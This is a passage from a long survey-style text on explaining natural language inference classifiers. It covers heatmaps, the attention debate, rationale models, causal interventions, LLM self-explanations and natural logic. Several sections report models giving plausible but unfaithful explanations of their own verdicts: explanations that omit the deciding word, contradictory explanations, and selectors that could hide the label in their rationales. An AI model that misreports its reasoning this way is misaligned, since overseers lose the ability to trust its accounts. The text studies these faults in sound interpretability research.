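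The paper's main explanation is overconfidence. Training rewards the network for giving high probabilities to the right labels of real sentences, but doesn't teach it to make low-confidence predictions for fragments. A further experiment suggests that the dataset also played a part. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced inputs for each label to a second network with a different design, which produced the same label 81.3% of the time. A quirk of one network probably wouldn't transfer so well, so both may have learned the same clues from SNLI, which would fit the success of hypothesis-only classifiers.

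Input reduction also shows that a word's score depends on which other words are present. In a reading-comprehension question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step. After the program deleted the least important word, "advertisement" became the least important of those left. A heatmap gives one set of scores for the full sentence and doesn't show how much they can change when words are removed. The surviving word also doesn't explain the classifier's original decision. "Dancing" was enough to keep the label, but the network may have relied on other words when it had the whole hypothesis.

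Feng and colleagues then trained the network further, rewarding it for spreading its probability across the labels on reduced inputs. SNLI accuracy stayed at 85.7%, and the average reduced hypothesis grew from 1.5 to 2.2 words. The dancing example was now reduced to "two man dancing", which at least contains a possible reason for the contradiction. But people's accuracy on reduced entailments rose only from 28% to 32%.

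### Do the highlights match the words people choose?

Most comparisons of these methods use human highlights as the standard. In the e-SNLI dataset, annotators marked the words they considered essential to each label. For example, given the premise "Children smiling and waving at a camera" and the hypothesis "The kids are frowning", they would probably mark "smiling" and "frowning".

*Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues, 2019) compares several methods of highlighting words, using a recurrent network that was about 81% accurate. One method, Anchors, looks for a small set of words that keeps the label fixed while other words change. Another highlights every word whose attention weight passes a threshold. The researchers also trained a version of the network with penalties that pushed its attention onto fewer words. The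 table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of highlighted words that people had also marked with the share of human-marked words that the method highlighted.

| Method | F1, premise | F1, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Attention above a threshold | 19.6% | 39.9% |
| Attention with training penalties | 22.2% | 57.8% |
| Anchors | 27.1% | 58.0% |
| LIME | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Tagger trained on human highlights | 55.7% | 65.4% |

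As a baseline, highlighting every word would have an F1 of about 31% on premises and 52% on hypotheses, based on the precision that Thorne and colleagues report for it. Plain attention scored lower on both, and Anchors scored lower on premises. LIME was the best of the methods that did not learn from human highlights, but it took 64 seconds per pair, compared with 10 for Anchors and 0.01 for attention.

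Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison with BERT on MultiNLI. Their annotators marked the conflicting words in contradictions, the premise words that support the hypothesis in entailments, and the hypothesis words with no support in neutral pairs. The table shows how often each method's top-scoring word was one the annotators had marked.

| Method | Conflicting words | Supporting words | Unsupported words | Network runs per pair |
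|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 28.9% | 59.3% | 53.7% | none |
| Gradient size | 70.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 55.9% | 86.8% | 65.2% | 300 |
| LIME | 63.7% | 90.5% | 73.5% | 5,000 |
| Leave-one-out | 60.1% | 95.0% | 65.3% | about 40 |
| Kim and colleagues' generator | 75.0% | 96.5% | 81.7% | 1 |

The best standard method depends on the label. The gradient method scores 10 points higher than leave-one-out on contradictions but 14 points lower on entailments, so the two must often highlight different words for the same pair. Someone who ran both on a disputed verdict could get two different explanations.

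The generator in the last row is an extra output layer that Kim and colleagues trained alongside the classifier. During training, a program deletes random stretches of text and finds the deletion that changes the label's probability most. The generator learns to predict which words that deletion removed. Adding the generator barely changes the classifier's accuracy, which is 84.5% with it and 84.4% without it.

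Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, however, and can penalise a faithful method. If a network calls "Nobody is walking" a contradiction because of "Nobody" alone, a faithful heatmap should leave the premise blank. Annotators would probably mark the walking woman in the premise, so the heatmap would lose points for omitting her. Conversely, the tagger in Thorne and colleagues' table scored highest, but it tended to mark words that are common in human highlights, such as "man" and "dog", whether or not they explained the label.

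Kim and colleagues also ran a test that used the network instead of human judges. They deleted words from 2,000 contradictions in order of importance and measured how fast the classifier's accuracy fell. It fell fastest when their generator ranked the words. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, though it favours a generator that learned from the effects of deletions.

Even a highlight that faithfully marks the words a classifier used doesn't show how those words are related. For example, highlighting "woman" and "person" doesn't show that every woman is a person. A free-text explanation can include that fact, but it too may misrepresent how the classifier decided, even if it reads fluently.

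### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seem to have an advantage over the other scores because the network uses them to compute its output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that this doesn't make them a faithful explanation. They tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer on SNLI and several other datasets.

Their first test compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out, using Kendall's τ. This takes every pair of words and checks whether two measures rank them in the same order:

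τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

On SNLI, τ averaged between 0.36 and 0.42 for attention and gradients, depending on the label, and between 0.43 and 0.44 for attention and leave-one-out. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that two measures put 70% of word pairs in the same order. That is weak agreement for two explanations of the same decision, but attention may not be the cause. On SNLI, gradients and leave-one-out did not agree with each other considerably better than attention agreed with leave-one-out, although they did on most datasets.

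Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of trained networks. They searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output only slightly, by at most 0.01 for text classification. For a negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste", but the search found weights that favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction. They argued that if both heatmaps fit the output, neither can show that the network decided because of the highlighted word.

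Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search for alternative weights allows too much freedom, because it picks new weights for each text separately, without using the part of the network that normally computes them. No trained network had produced the alternative heatmaps. They also objected that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

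To make the test fairer, they trained a whole second network to match the first network's predictions while using different attention. Its loss was

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the predictions of the new and the original network, and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. TVD measures the distance between the predictions, KL measures how different the attention weights are, and λ sets how much that difference counts. On IMDb film reviews, the new network had clearly different attention from the original but a similar F1, 0.906 compared with 0.902. So Jain and Wallace were right that such alternatives exist, although the differences in attention were less extreme than in their own search.

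The alternative weights were less useful than the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On IMDb, the network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones. The original weights apparently carry information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't establish which words determined a particular verdict.

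Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only tasks with two labels and no sentence pairs. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend their adversarial training to NLI, but the method did not produce different attention. Attention may be harder to replace when a network compares two texts, or the training method may not suit the task.

For someone who needs a faithful explanation, Jain and Wallace have the stronger case. They suspect the problem comes from the recurrent layers, which mix information from the whole sentence into each word's vector before attention is applied. When "waste" gets a large weight, the vector being weighted may therefore describe much of the review. In simpler networks that don't mix the words first, attention agreed better with gradients, and on SNLI τ rose to between 0.53 and 0.59. BERT mixes information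 across positions in every layer, so the same objection should apply to it.

Training can make attention look more convincing. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) trained attention to follow the e-SNLI highlights and beat the previous best F1 for hypotheses by 3.1 points. Such training brings the heatmap closer to what people would mark, but the label could still depend on other information in the network.

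### Selecting the words before classifying

A rationale model is designed to guarantee faithfulness. One network, the selector, picks out part of the input as the rationale. A second network, the classifier, receives only those words and returns the label. The classifier therefore can't have used any other words, which is a stronger guarantee than any heatmap offers.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how the selector could defeat this design. In its example, a model classifies reviews as positive or negative. A hidden network inside the selector classifies the whole review, and the selector then passes on the first word if the answer is positive or the first two words if it is negative. The classifier only has to count the words. The model can be as accurate as the hidden network, but its rationales do not show why it judged a review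 positive or negative.

An entailment model could use the same trick, selecting one, two or three words to signal which of the three labels it chose. A user would notice rationales like that, but the code could be less obvious. In another version of the example, the selector decides first and then picks the three most positive or most negative words to match its answer. The rationale looks sensible but doesn't show how the selector decided. Requiring short rationales doesn't prevent hidden codes, because there are 28 ways to choose two words from eight, and a code for three labels needs only three of them.

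This proves that the design alone doesn't make a model interpretable, but not that selectors learn such codes in ordinary training. Zheng and colleagues instead examined whether people can understand how real selectors choose. They trained two rationale models on film-review sentences and replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "big" for "great". Even when the prediction stayed the same, the rationale changed in 34% of cases for the more accurate model and 23% for the other. In the more accurate model, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced.

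Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten examples of the model's choices and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give 40. The study was small and covered only one task, but it suggests that seeing the selected words doesn't help people predict which words the model will select in new sentences.

Rationale models might still be harder to mislead, because if the selector skips a distracting sentence, the classifier never receives it. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested this by adding misleading text to inputs. The models showed some promise, but the paper concludes that current ones may not be good enough at ignoring the added text. Training the selector on human rationales did not guarantee better robustness, though an augmented form of that training improved it by up to 4.9%.

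A model's predictions can be robust even when its explanations are not. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) inserted trigger words chosen to change which words the models selected as their rationale without changing the prediction. The models often dropped the words that people had marked and selected triggers or meaningless tokens instead. An auditor who checked only the labels would miss this attack. Training that made the predictions more robust did not make the rationales significantly more robust.

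### Looking for an algorithm inside the network

Highlights show at best which input words mattered, not what the network computed from them. To find that out, researchers examine the network's activations, often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from them. If a probe can tell from BERT's vectors whether one word is more general than another, the vectors contain that information, but BERT may not use it.

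An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers. To test whether the network stores the sum of the first two at location L, a researcher runs it on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activation at L, and pastes it into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If L holds that sum and the network uses it, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If this works for every pair of inputs, L plays the same role in the network as the stored sum does in an algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third. If every step of the algorithm has such a match in the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

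Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, had applied the technique to a small part of entailment, the way "not" reverses the relation between a specific word and a general one. Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 pairs that differ by a single word. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the reverse doesn't follow. Without "not", the two labels swap. A short algorithm solves every pair:

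1. Find which of the two differing words is more general, and take the entailment relation between them.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse that relation.
3. Return the result as the label.

A BERT classifier trained on SNLI correctly classified 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it. It had apparently learned the relations between words but not that "not" reverses them. It had little chance to learn this from SNLI, where only 38 examples have a negation in both sentences. After further training on some of the negated pairs, BERT reached 90.0% on negated pairs with different words, and its SNLI accuracy barely changed.

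High accuracy alone didn't show that BERT had learned the algorithm, so the researchers probed its activations at 36 locations for the relation from step 1. The probes could predict the relation at 34 of them, but such a widespread result is weak evidence of where BERT uses the relation, or whether it uses it at all. The interventions were more selective. The researchers chose the most promising location, which was in the third layer at the changed word of the hypothesis. They swapped the activations there between every pair of examples, making about seven million swaps in all.

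BERT follows a readable three-step algorithm on some sentences about some words. It behaved exactly as the algorithm predicted within four groups of examples, containing 98, 63, 47 and 37 pairs. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since the expected number of random groups larger than 20 is less than one hundred-millionth. But the largest group is under 4% of the dataset and covers only 13 of the 69 specific words in MoNLI. The match could extend further, because the team searched only one location thoroughly and used a quick method to find the groups.

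The 2021 study used a harder dataset, MQNLI, whose sentences combine words such as "every", "some" and "no" with negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program generated the sentences from templates and labelled them with natural logic, a calculus that derives the relation between two sentences from the relations between their matching phrases. BERT scored 88.5% on the hardest fair test, compared with 46.3% for a recurrent network.

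For each kind of phrase, Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT also computes the relation between the two matching phrases and uses it to reach the label. They swapped activations among 1,000 examples that BERT had labelled correctly, then looked for the largest set in which every swap had the predicted effect. For almost every kind of phrase, this set was substantial for BERT and much smaller for the recurrent network. The best match for the object phrase, such as "bread" in "no bread", was in BERT's fourth layer. Probes again found the same information almost everywhere, while the swaps identified a few locations.

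This is good evidence that a network can contain part of a readable calculation. But the match is partial and holds separately for each phrase, so it doesn't show that BERT carries out the whole calculation on one sentence. Geiger and colleagues also trained the networks on the relations between matching phrases as well as on whole sentences, and ordinary SNLI classifiers aren't trained on those relations. This extra training may have encouraged BERT to store them.

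Finding a relevant component doesn't necessarily explain much of a classifier's behaviour. For example, amplifying the grammatical components of Gemma 3 1B barely raised its HANS score.

Both of Geiger's studies could start from a known algorithm because that algorithm had produced the labels. SNLI's labels came from people's votes, so a researcher would first have to propose an algorithm that might explain a network's answers. If the algorithm matched the network on only some examples, the network's other answers would still be unexplained.

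## Can a model explain its own verdict in words?

A written explanation can state how two words are related, which highlighting them cannot do. Networks can learn to write explanations with their labels, and large language models write them on request, but these explanations may be plausible without being faithful to how the model chose its label.

### Half a million written reasons

In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues added a written explanation to every pair in SNLI so that networks could learn from these examples. They hired 6,325 online workers and showed them each pair with its correct label. Workers highlighted the words they thought essential to the label, then explained why it was right in a sentence using at least half of those words. The highlights had to fit the label, so a contradiction needed at least one in each text, while a neutral pair allowed them only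 in the hypothesis. Later systems also used the highlights for training. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

Some workers pasted the two texts into a stock phrase, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers searched for close matches to these phrases and collected new explanations to replace the 11% that matched. They estimated the remaining error rate at 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailments, where workers often gave only one of several reasons needed.

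Explanations are much harder to guess than labels. When Camburu and colleagues gave a network only the hypothesis, it got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. A network that writes a correct explanation has therefore probably used the premise, though perhaps only for the explanation and not for the label. The workers who wrote the training explanations already knew the label, so a network that imitates them learns to justify a label rather than to report how it chose one.

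### Explaining before or after the decision

In a predict-then-explain design, the network chooses a label and then writes an explanation for it. In an explain-then-predict design, one network writes an explanation without being given a label, and a second network chooses the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues built both from the same kind of recurrent network. They themselves judged the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, counting only pairs that the model had labeled correctly.

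| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | |
| Predict-then-explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Explaining before predicting lowered accuracy by about two points but produced better explanations. The order may not be the only cause, because the researchers tuned the predict-then-explain network for label accuracy and the other two for the quality of their text. The predict-then-explain network also explained badly outside SNLI. On MultiNLI it labeled 57% of pairs correctly, but fewer than 2% of its explanations for those pairs were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic.

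In an explain-then-predict model, the second network sees only the explanation. This does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful, because the first network can decide on a label and encode it in the explanation. Rationale models have the same weakness. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue in *NILE* that the first network has to work out the label before it can write the right kind of explanation. The wording then reveals the label, since people tend to explain entailments with "X implies Y", neutral pairs with "Just because X doesn't mean Y", and contradictions with "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". Camburu and colleagues had found that a network could recover the label from a human explanation alone 96.8% of the time.

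Suppose the first network predicts contradiction because the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping". It might then generate the explanation "A woman cannot be walking and sleeping at the same time", and the second network can return the right label from "cannot" and "at the same time" alone. The explanation describes a comparison between the two texts, but the verdict came from an annotation artefact, the word "sleeping".

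### One explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, doesn't let the explanation writer choose the label. It has three text generators, each trained on the explanations for one label, and all three argue for their own label on every pair. If the premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis a cat, the entailment generator may have to write "A dog is a cat". A separate network then scores each explanation alongside the two texts, and the label with the highest score wins. In the simplest version, the score for label x is

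score(x) = w · F(premise, hypothesis, explanation for x)

The weights w and the network F are the same for all three labels, so the network has to use the explanations in some way to give the labels different scores.

The network could still recognise the style of an entailment explanation, ignore the reason given, and use only the premise and hypothesis to decide whether the entailment holds. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the network had to score the right explanation above explanations for the same label taken from other pairs. They then swapped each test explanation for a random one written for the same label. Without the extra training, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the content of the explanations had hardly mattered. With the extra training, it fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to guessing.

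A more common test, in which the scoring network sees the explanations without the premise and hypothesis, would have favoured the wrong system. The version without the extra training got 69.4% of labels right on this test, and the improved version got 46.1%. The first version was relying on the style of its explanations, but its higher score could be mistaken for greater reliance on their content.

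The full system reached about 91% on SNLI's test set, less than a percentage point below a similar network that didn't have to use explanations. The best version that scored the explanations without seeing the two texts reached 88.1%. NILE improves faithfulness, but only to a limited extent. Random explanations usually concern different people and events, so the network could pass the swapping test by checking that an explanation is on topic and then classifying the pair from the two texts alone. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other shortcuts of this kind may remain.

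### Explanations that people prefer to human ones

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) replaced the special designs with T5, a network that turns one text into another. They trained it to output the label followed by an explanation whenever the input began with "explain". The largest version, with 11 billion weights, labelled 92.3% of SNLI pairs correctly. Five raters judged whether each of 100 explanations supported its label. A majority approved 90% of the network's explanations, compared with 78% of the human-written explanations in e-SNLI.

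With only 100 explanations in its training data, the network still wrote text closer to the human explanations than the previous best system did, and its label accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the network largely picked up a style of explaining, with little effect on how it classified. The raters judged how plausible the explanations were, and Narang and colleagues warn that the network could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

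### Contradictory explanations from one network

One way to check an explanation is to ask a related question and compare the answers. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, automated this for the explain-then-predict network with attention. They first trained a reverse network, which takes a premise and an explanation and produces a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation. For each test pair, the search then went as follows:

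1. Record the explanation that the original network writes.
2. Make statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by moving its content into the stock phrase for another label.
3. Give the reverse network the premise and each contradictory statement, and collect the hypotheses it produces.
4. Give the original network the premise with each new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

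One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the network predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and generated "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search found 1,044 contradictions from 9,824 test pairs, 540 of them distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which implies about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. The true number is probably higher, since the search counted only exact matches. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had failed, so a user who tried a few questions might easily conclude that the network was consistent.

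Contradictory explanations prove that something is wrong, but they don't show whether at least one explanation is unfaithful or the network reasoned badly and reported its reasoning accurately. For example, a network that answers questions about a picture might recognise a dog when asked about animals but miss it when asked about huskies. Its explanations "There is a dog" and "There is no dog" would then both be faithful.

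### Does the explanation mention the word that changed the verdict?

Counterfactual tests check for unfaithful explanations more directly. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into a pair until the model's label changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of them. One premise described a man in a black suit, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit". The model labeled the pair neutral, with the explanation "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changed to contradiction. The model's new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", although the sensible reason would be that the suit is black.

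They tested four designs built on a small version of T5. Some insertions came from a network trained to find words that change the label, and others were random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines both kinds for e-SNLI.

| Design | Pairs where an insertion changed the label | Explanation omitted the insertion, share of those pairs | Explanation omitted the insertion, share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
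| One model, explanation not based on the label | 65.0% | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| One model, explanation based on the label | 63.8% | 48.6% | 31.1% |
| Separate models, explanation first | 61.2% | 58.3% | 35.6% |
| Separate models, one explanation per label | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |

About half of the explanations left out the words that had changed the verdict. No design was consistently better across the study's three datasets. Writing the explanation first didn't help on e-SNLI. Neither did writing one for every label, as NILE does, though the version tested lacked NILE's extra training.

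A second test turns the model's explanation into a new pair. For a neutral pair, one model wrote "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, the same model answered entailment, so its stated reason didn't support its verdict. Atanasova and colleagues could build such pairs for 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI test set. Their results table lists unfaithful explanations for 8% to 10% of the whole set, although their text gives a maximum of 14%.

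Neither test can prove an explanation faithful, because an explanation can mention the inserted word and still be wrong about everything else. An explanation that omits the word isn't necessarily unfaithful either, because the word might have changed the verdict indirectly, by making the model rely more on other parts of the text.

The insertion test also has a loophole: a model that repeats the whole input as its explanation will always mention the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, close it by also counting the insertions that made no difference. Let a be the number of insertions that changed the label and appear in the explanation, and b the number that changed it and don't appear. Let c and d be the same two counts for insertions that left the label alone. The score is the correlation

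φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the label, and the explanations mention 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Then φ = (12 × 72 − 8 × 8) / 1,600 = 0.5. A model gets no credit for mentioning every insertion or for mentioning them at random.

### Are larger models more faithful?

Siegel and colleagues applied such measures to 75 language models, using e-SNLI and two sets of common-sense questions. Larger models within each family gave more faithful explanations, and so did models that did better on the tasks.

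Even so, one of the largest, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights, gave conflicting explanations for two nearly identical premises. The first premise described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the hypothesis was "An older man is outdoors". The model gave neutral a probability of 99.8%, and its explanation was that the man could be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave entailment 93.8%, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies he is outdoors. Each explanation is reasonable alone, but they treat the same fact in opposite ways, and the second doesn't mention "greyish", the word that changed the verdict.

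*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also finds that faithfulness rises sharply with model size. The model explains its answer by editing the input in a way it claims would change that answer, then classifies the edited version. On e-SNLI, faithfulness rose from 0.198 to 0.885 between the smallest and largest LLaMA models, and from 0.514 to 0.936 for Qwen. Across the study, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from general competence, since a good model can write an obvious contradiction and label it correctly without identifying what produced its original answer.

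The same doubt applies to the results on inserted words. Siegel and colleagues note that these are common-sense tasks, on which an accurate model's real reason probably doesn't conflict with a plausible one. A model that has learned to write explanations people find convincing may then be faithful by coincidence. Its explanations would stop being faithful when it relies on something people wouldn't accept, which is when faithfulness matters most.

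Plausibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) gave models e-SNLI pairs in other languages and asked for explanations in either the same language or English. Accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. With English explanations, agreement between the words Qwen2.5-7B cited and those humans chose rose from 0.375 to 0.507 for Bengali pairs. But for Hindi pairs, a measure of how much the prediction depends on the cited words fell from 0.719 to 0.461. An English-speaking auditor would find such explanations easier to check but could also be more easily misled by them.

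Training can improve disclosure without a larger model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 8 billion weights each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, using e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their verdict. Both learned this fairly well, but their explanations still didn't mention the inserted word, and often stated that it had no effect. The researchers then rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion if and only if it had changed the verdict. The correlation φ rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and 0.40 for Qwen3.

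These gains may not be entirely real. Before training, Cheah and colleagues worked out which words changed the verdict. They didn't update that list, so the models could have raised their scores by shifting their verdicts to fit it. The explanations also became shorter, which reduces the risk of mentioning an irrelevant word but gives readers less to check.

### Using explanations to predict behaviour

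An imperfect explanation can still be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on this basis, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The tasks were yes-or-no judgements about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and a set of moral dilemmas. Other language models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

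gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were 80% accurate without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and every model's explanations helped on average.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation could help a little by replacing each one with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain dropped by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply, but a small part seems to depend on what a model can report about itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with human users as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues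 count its results as positive too.

Model size mattered less here than in the insertion tests. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size helps only up to a modest level of ability.

Written reasoning can influence a model's answer because it comes first, unlike an explanation added afterwards, but it is not necessarily a trustworthy account of the decision. Siegel and colleagues distinguish these two properties. Reasoning is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, while an explanation is faithful if it describes how the model decided. A model could depend on its written reasoning and still omit the word that decided its answer. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, stronger reasoning brought only limited gains, and using the reasoning text in place of the final explanation led to the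 same overall conclusion.

None of these prediction tasks involved entailment, but the method is easy to apply to it. If a classifier accepts "A person is walking" and explains that a woman is a person, it should also accept "A person is running" when the premise is "A woman is running". A developer can try several such pairs and reject the explanation if the predictions fail.

An individual explanation can still be worse than none. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

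## How can entailment be derived by editing one sentence into another?

A written explanation can mislead because the model's label doesn't have to follow from it. Natural logic calculates the label from the explanation, which is a list of small edits that turn the premise into the hypothesis. Each edit has a known effect on the meaning, and a fixed table combines these effects into the label. The sentences stay in ordinary English instead of being translated into formal logic.

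The approach goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, and the linguist George Lakoff named it natural logic in 1970. Many later systems draw on the version in *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009). Earlier versions could represent that one expression is more general than another, but not that two expressions exclude each other, so they couldn't show that "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle".

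### Seven relations

The calculus treats meanings as sets. "Woman" stands for the set of all women, and a sentence stands for the set of possible situations in which it is true. The same relations can therefore hold between words, phrases or sentences.

Two sets x and y divide the universe U into four regions: what is in both, only in x, only in y, and in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives 16 combinations. MacCartney and Manning ignore the nine in which x or y is empty or contains everything, because few everyday expressions describe such sets. The other seven are the basic relations. The last two columns of the table show what each relation becomes when the words follow "not" or "no".

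| Relation of x to y | Definition | Example | After "not" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | couch, sofa | equivalence | equivalence |
| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | crow, bird | reverse entailment | reverse entailment |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | European, French | forward entailment | forward entailment |
| Negation | no overlap, together fill U | human, nonhuman | negation | alternation |
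| Alternation | no overlap, don't fill U | cat, dog | cover | independence |
| Cover | overlap, together fill U | animal, nonhuman | alternation | alternation |
| Independence | anything else | hungry, hippo | independence | independence |

If the premise is equivalent to the hypothesis or forward-entails it, the label is entailment. Negation and alternation both mean contradiction, and the other three relations mean neutral.

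Every edit produces one of these relations. Replacing a word gives the relation between the old word and the new one, which a program can often look up in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Deleting a modifier normally gives forward entailment, since a blonde woman is a woman, and inserting one gives reverse entailment. Some words need their own entries. Deleting "former" or "refused to" gives alternation, because a former student is not a student and "He refused to fight" contradicts "He fought". Deleting "managed to" gives equivalence.

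### How the context changes a relation

The relation between two words may differ from the relation between the sentences that contain them. "Woman" forward-entails "person", and "A woman is walking" forward-entails "A person is walking". After "no" the direction reverses, so "No person is walking" entails "No woman is walking", but not the other way round. MacCartney and Manning use the term projection for working out the relation between the sentences from the relation between the words. A context that keeps the direction is upward monotone, and one that reverses it is downward monotone. "Most" is neither for the noun after it, so "Most humans talk" neither entails nor follows from "Most animals talk".

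A word can be inside several such contexts, and the program applies them from the innermost outwards. In "Nobody can enter without pants", replacing "pants" with "clothes" starts as a forward entailment. "Without" reverses it and "nobody" reverses it again, so the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes".

### Joining the edits

The last operation, the join, combines the relations along the chain. If relation R holds between x and y, and S holds between y and z, the join gives the relation between x and z:

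R ⋈ S = {⟨x, z⟩ : for some y, ⟨x, y⟩ ∈ R and ⟨y, z⟩ ∈ S}

The table below shows two complete derivations. Each begins with a premise, and each later row makes one edit.

| Edit | Resulting sentence | Relation between the words | Relation after projection | Joined with earlier edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | A blonde woman is walking | | | |
| Delete "blonde" | A woman is walking | forward | forward | forward |
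| Replace "woman" with "person" | A person is walking | forward | forward | forward |
| Premise | No person is walking | | | |
| Replace "person" with "woman" | No woman is walking | reverse | forward | forward |
| Insert "blonde" | No blonde woman is walking | reverse | forward | forward |

Both premises entail their hypotheses. The second derivation goes through the same words in the opposite order, and it yields entailment because "no" reverses both relations.

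One more edit to the first derivation produces a contradiction. Replacing "a" with "no" in "A person is walking" gives negation, and joining forward entailment with negation gives alternation, so "A blonde woman is walking" contradicts "No person is walking". Making the edits in a different order gives the same result here. MacCartney and Manning find that this is typical, but they can't guarantee it.

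### Where the calculus stops

Of the 49 possible joins, 32 give a single relation, and the other 17 leave several relations possible. For example, forward entailment followed by reverse entailment rules out only negation and cover.

The premise "A blonde woman is walking" can be turned into the hypothesis "A woman is walking to work" with two edits. Deleting "blonde" gives forward entailment and inserting "to work" gives reverse entailment, so their join is uninformative. NatLog, the program that MacCartney and Manning built on their calculus, treats any join that leaves the relation unsettled as independence, so it would correctly return neutral.

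The program also returns neutral for "A woman is walking" and "A female person is walking", because replacing "woman" with "person" gives forward entailment and inserting "female" gives reverse entailment. This time neutral is wrong, because a woman is a female person. By the time "female" is inserted, the calculation no longer includes the fact that the person was a woman. A dictionary entry relating "woman" directly to "female person" would fix only this case.

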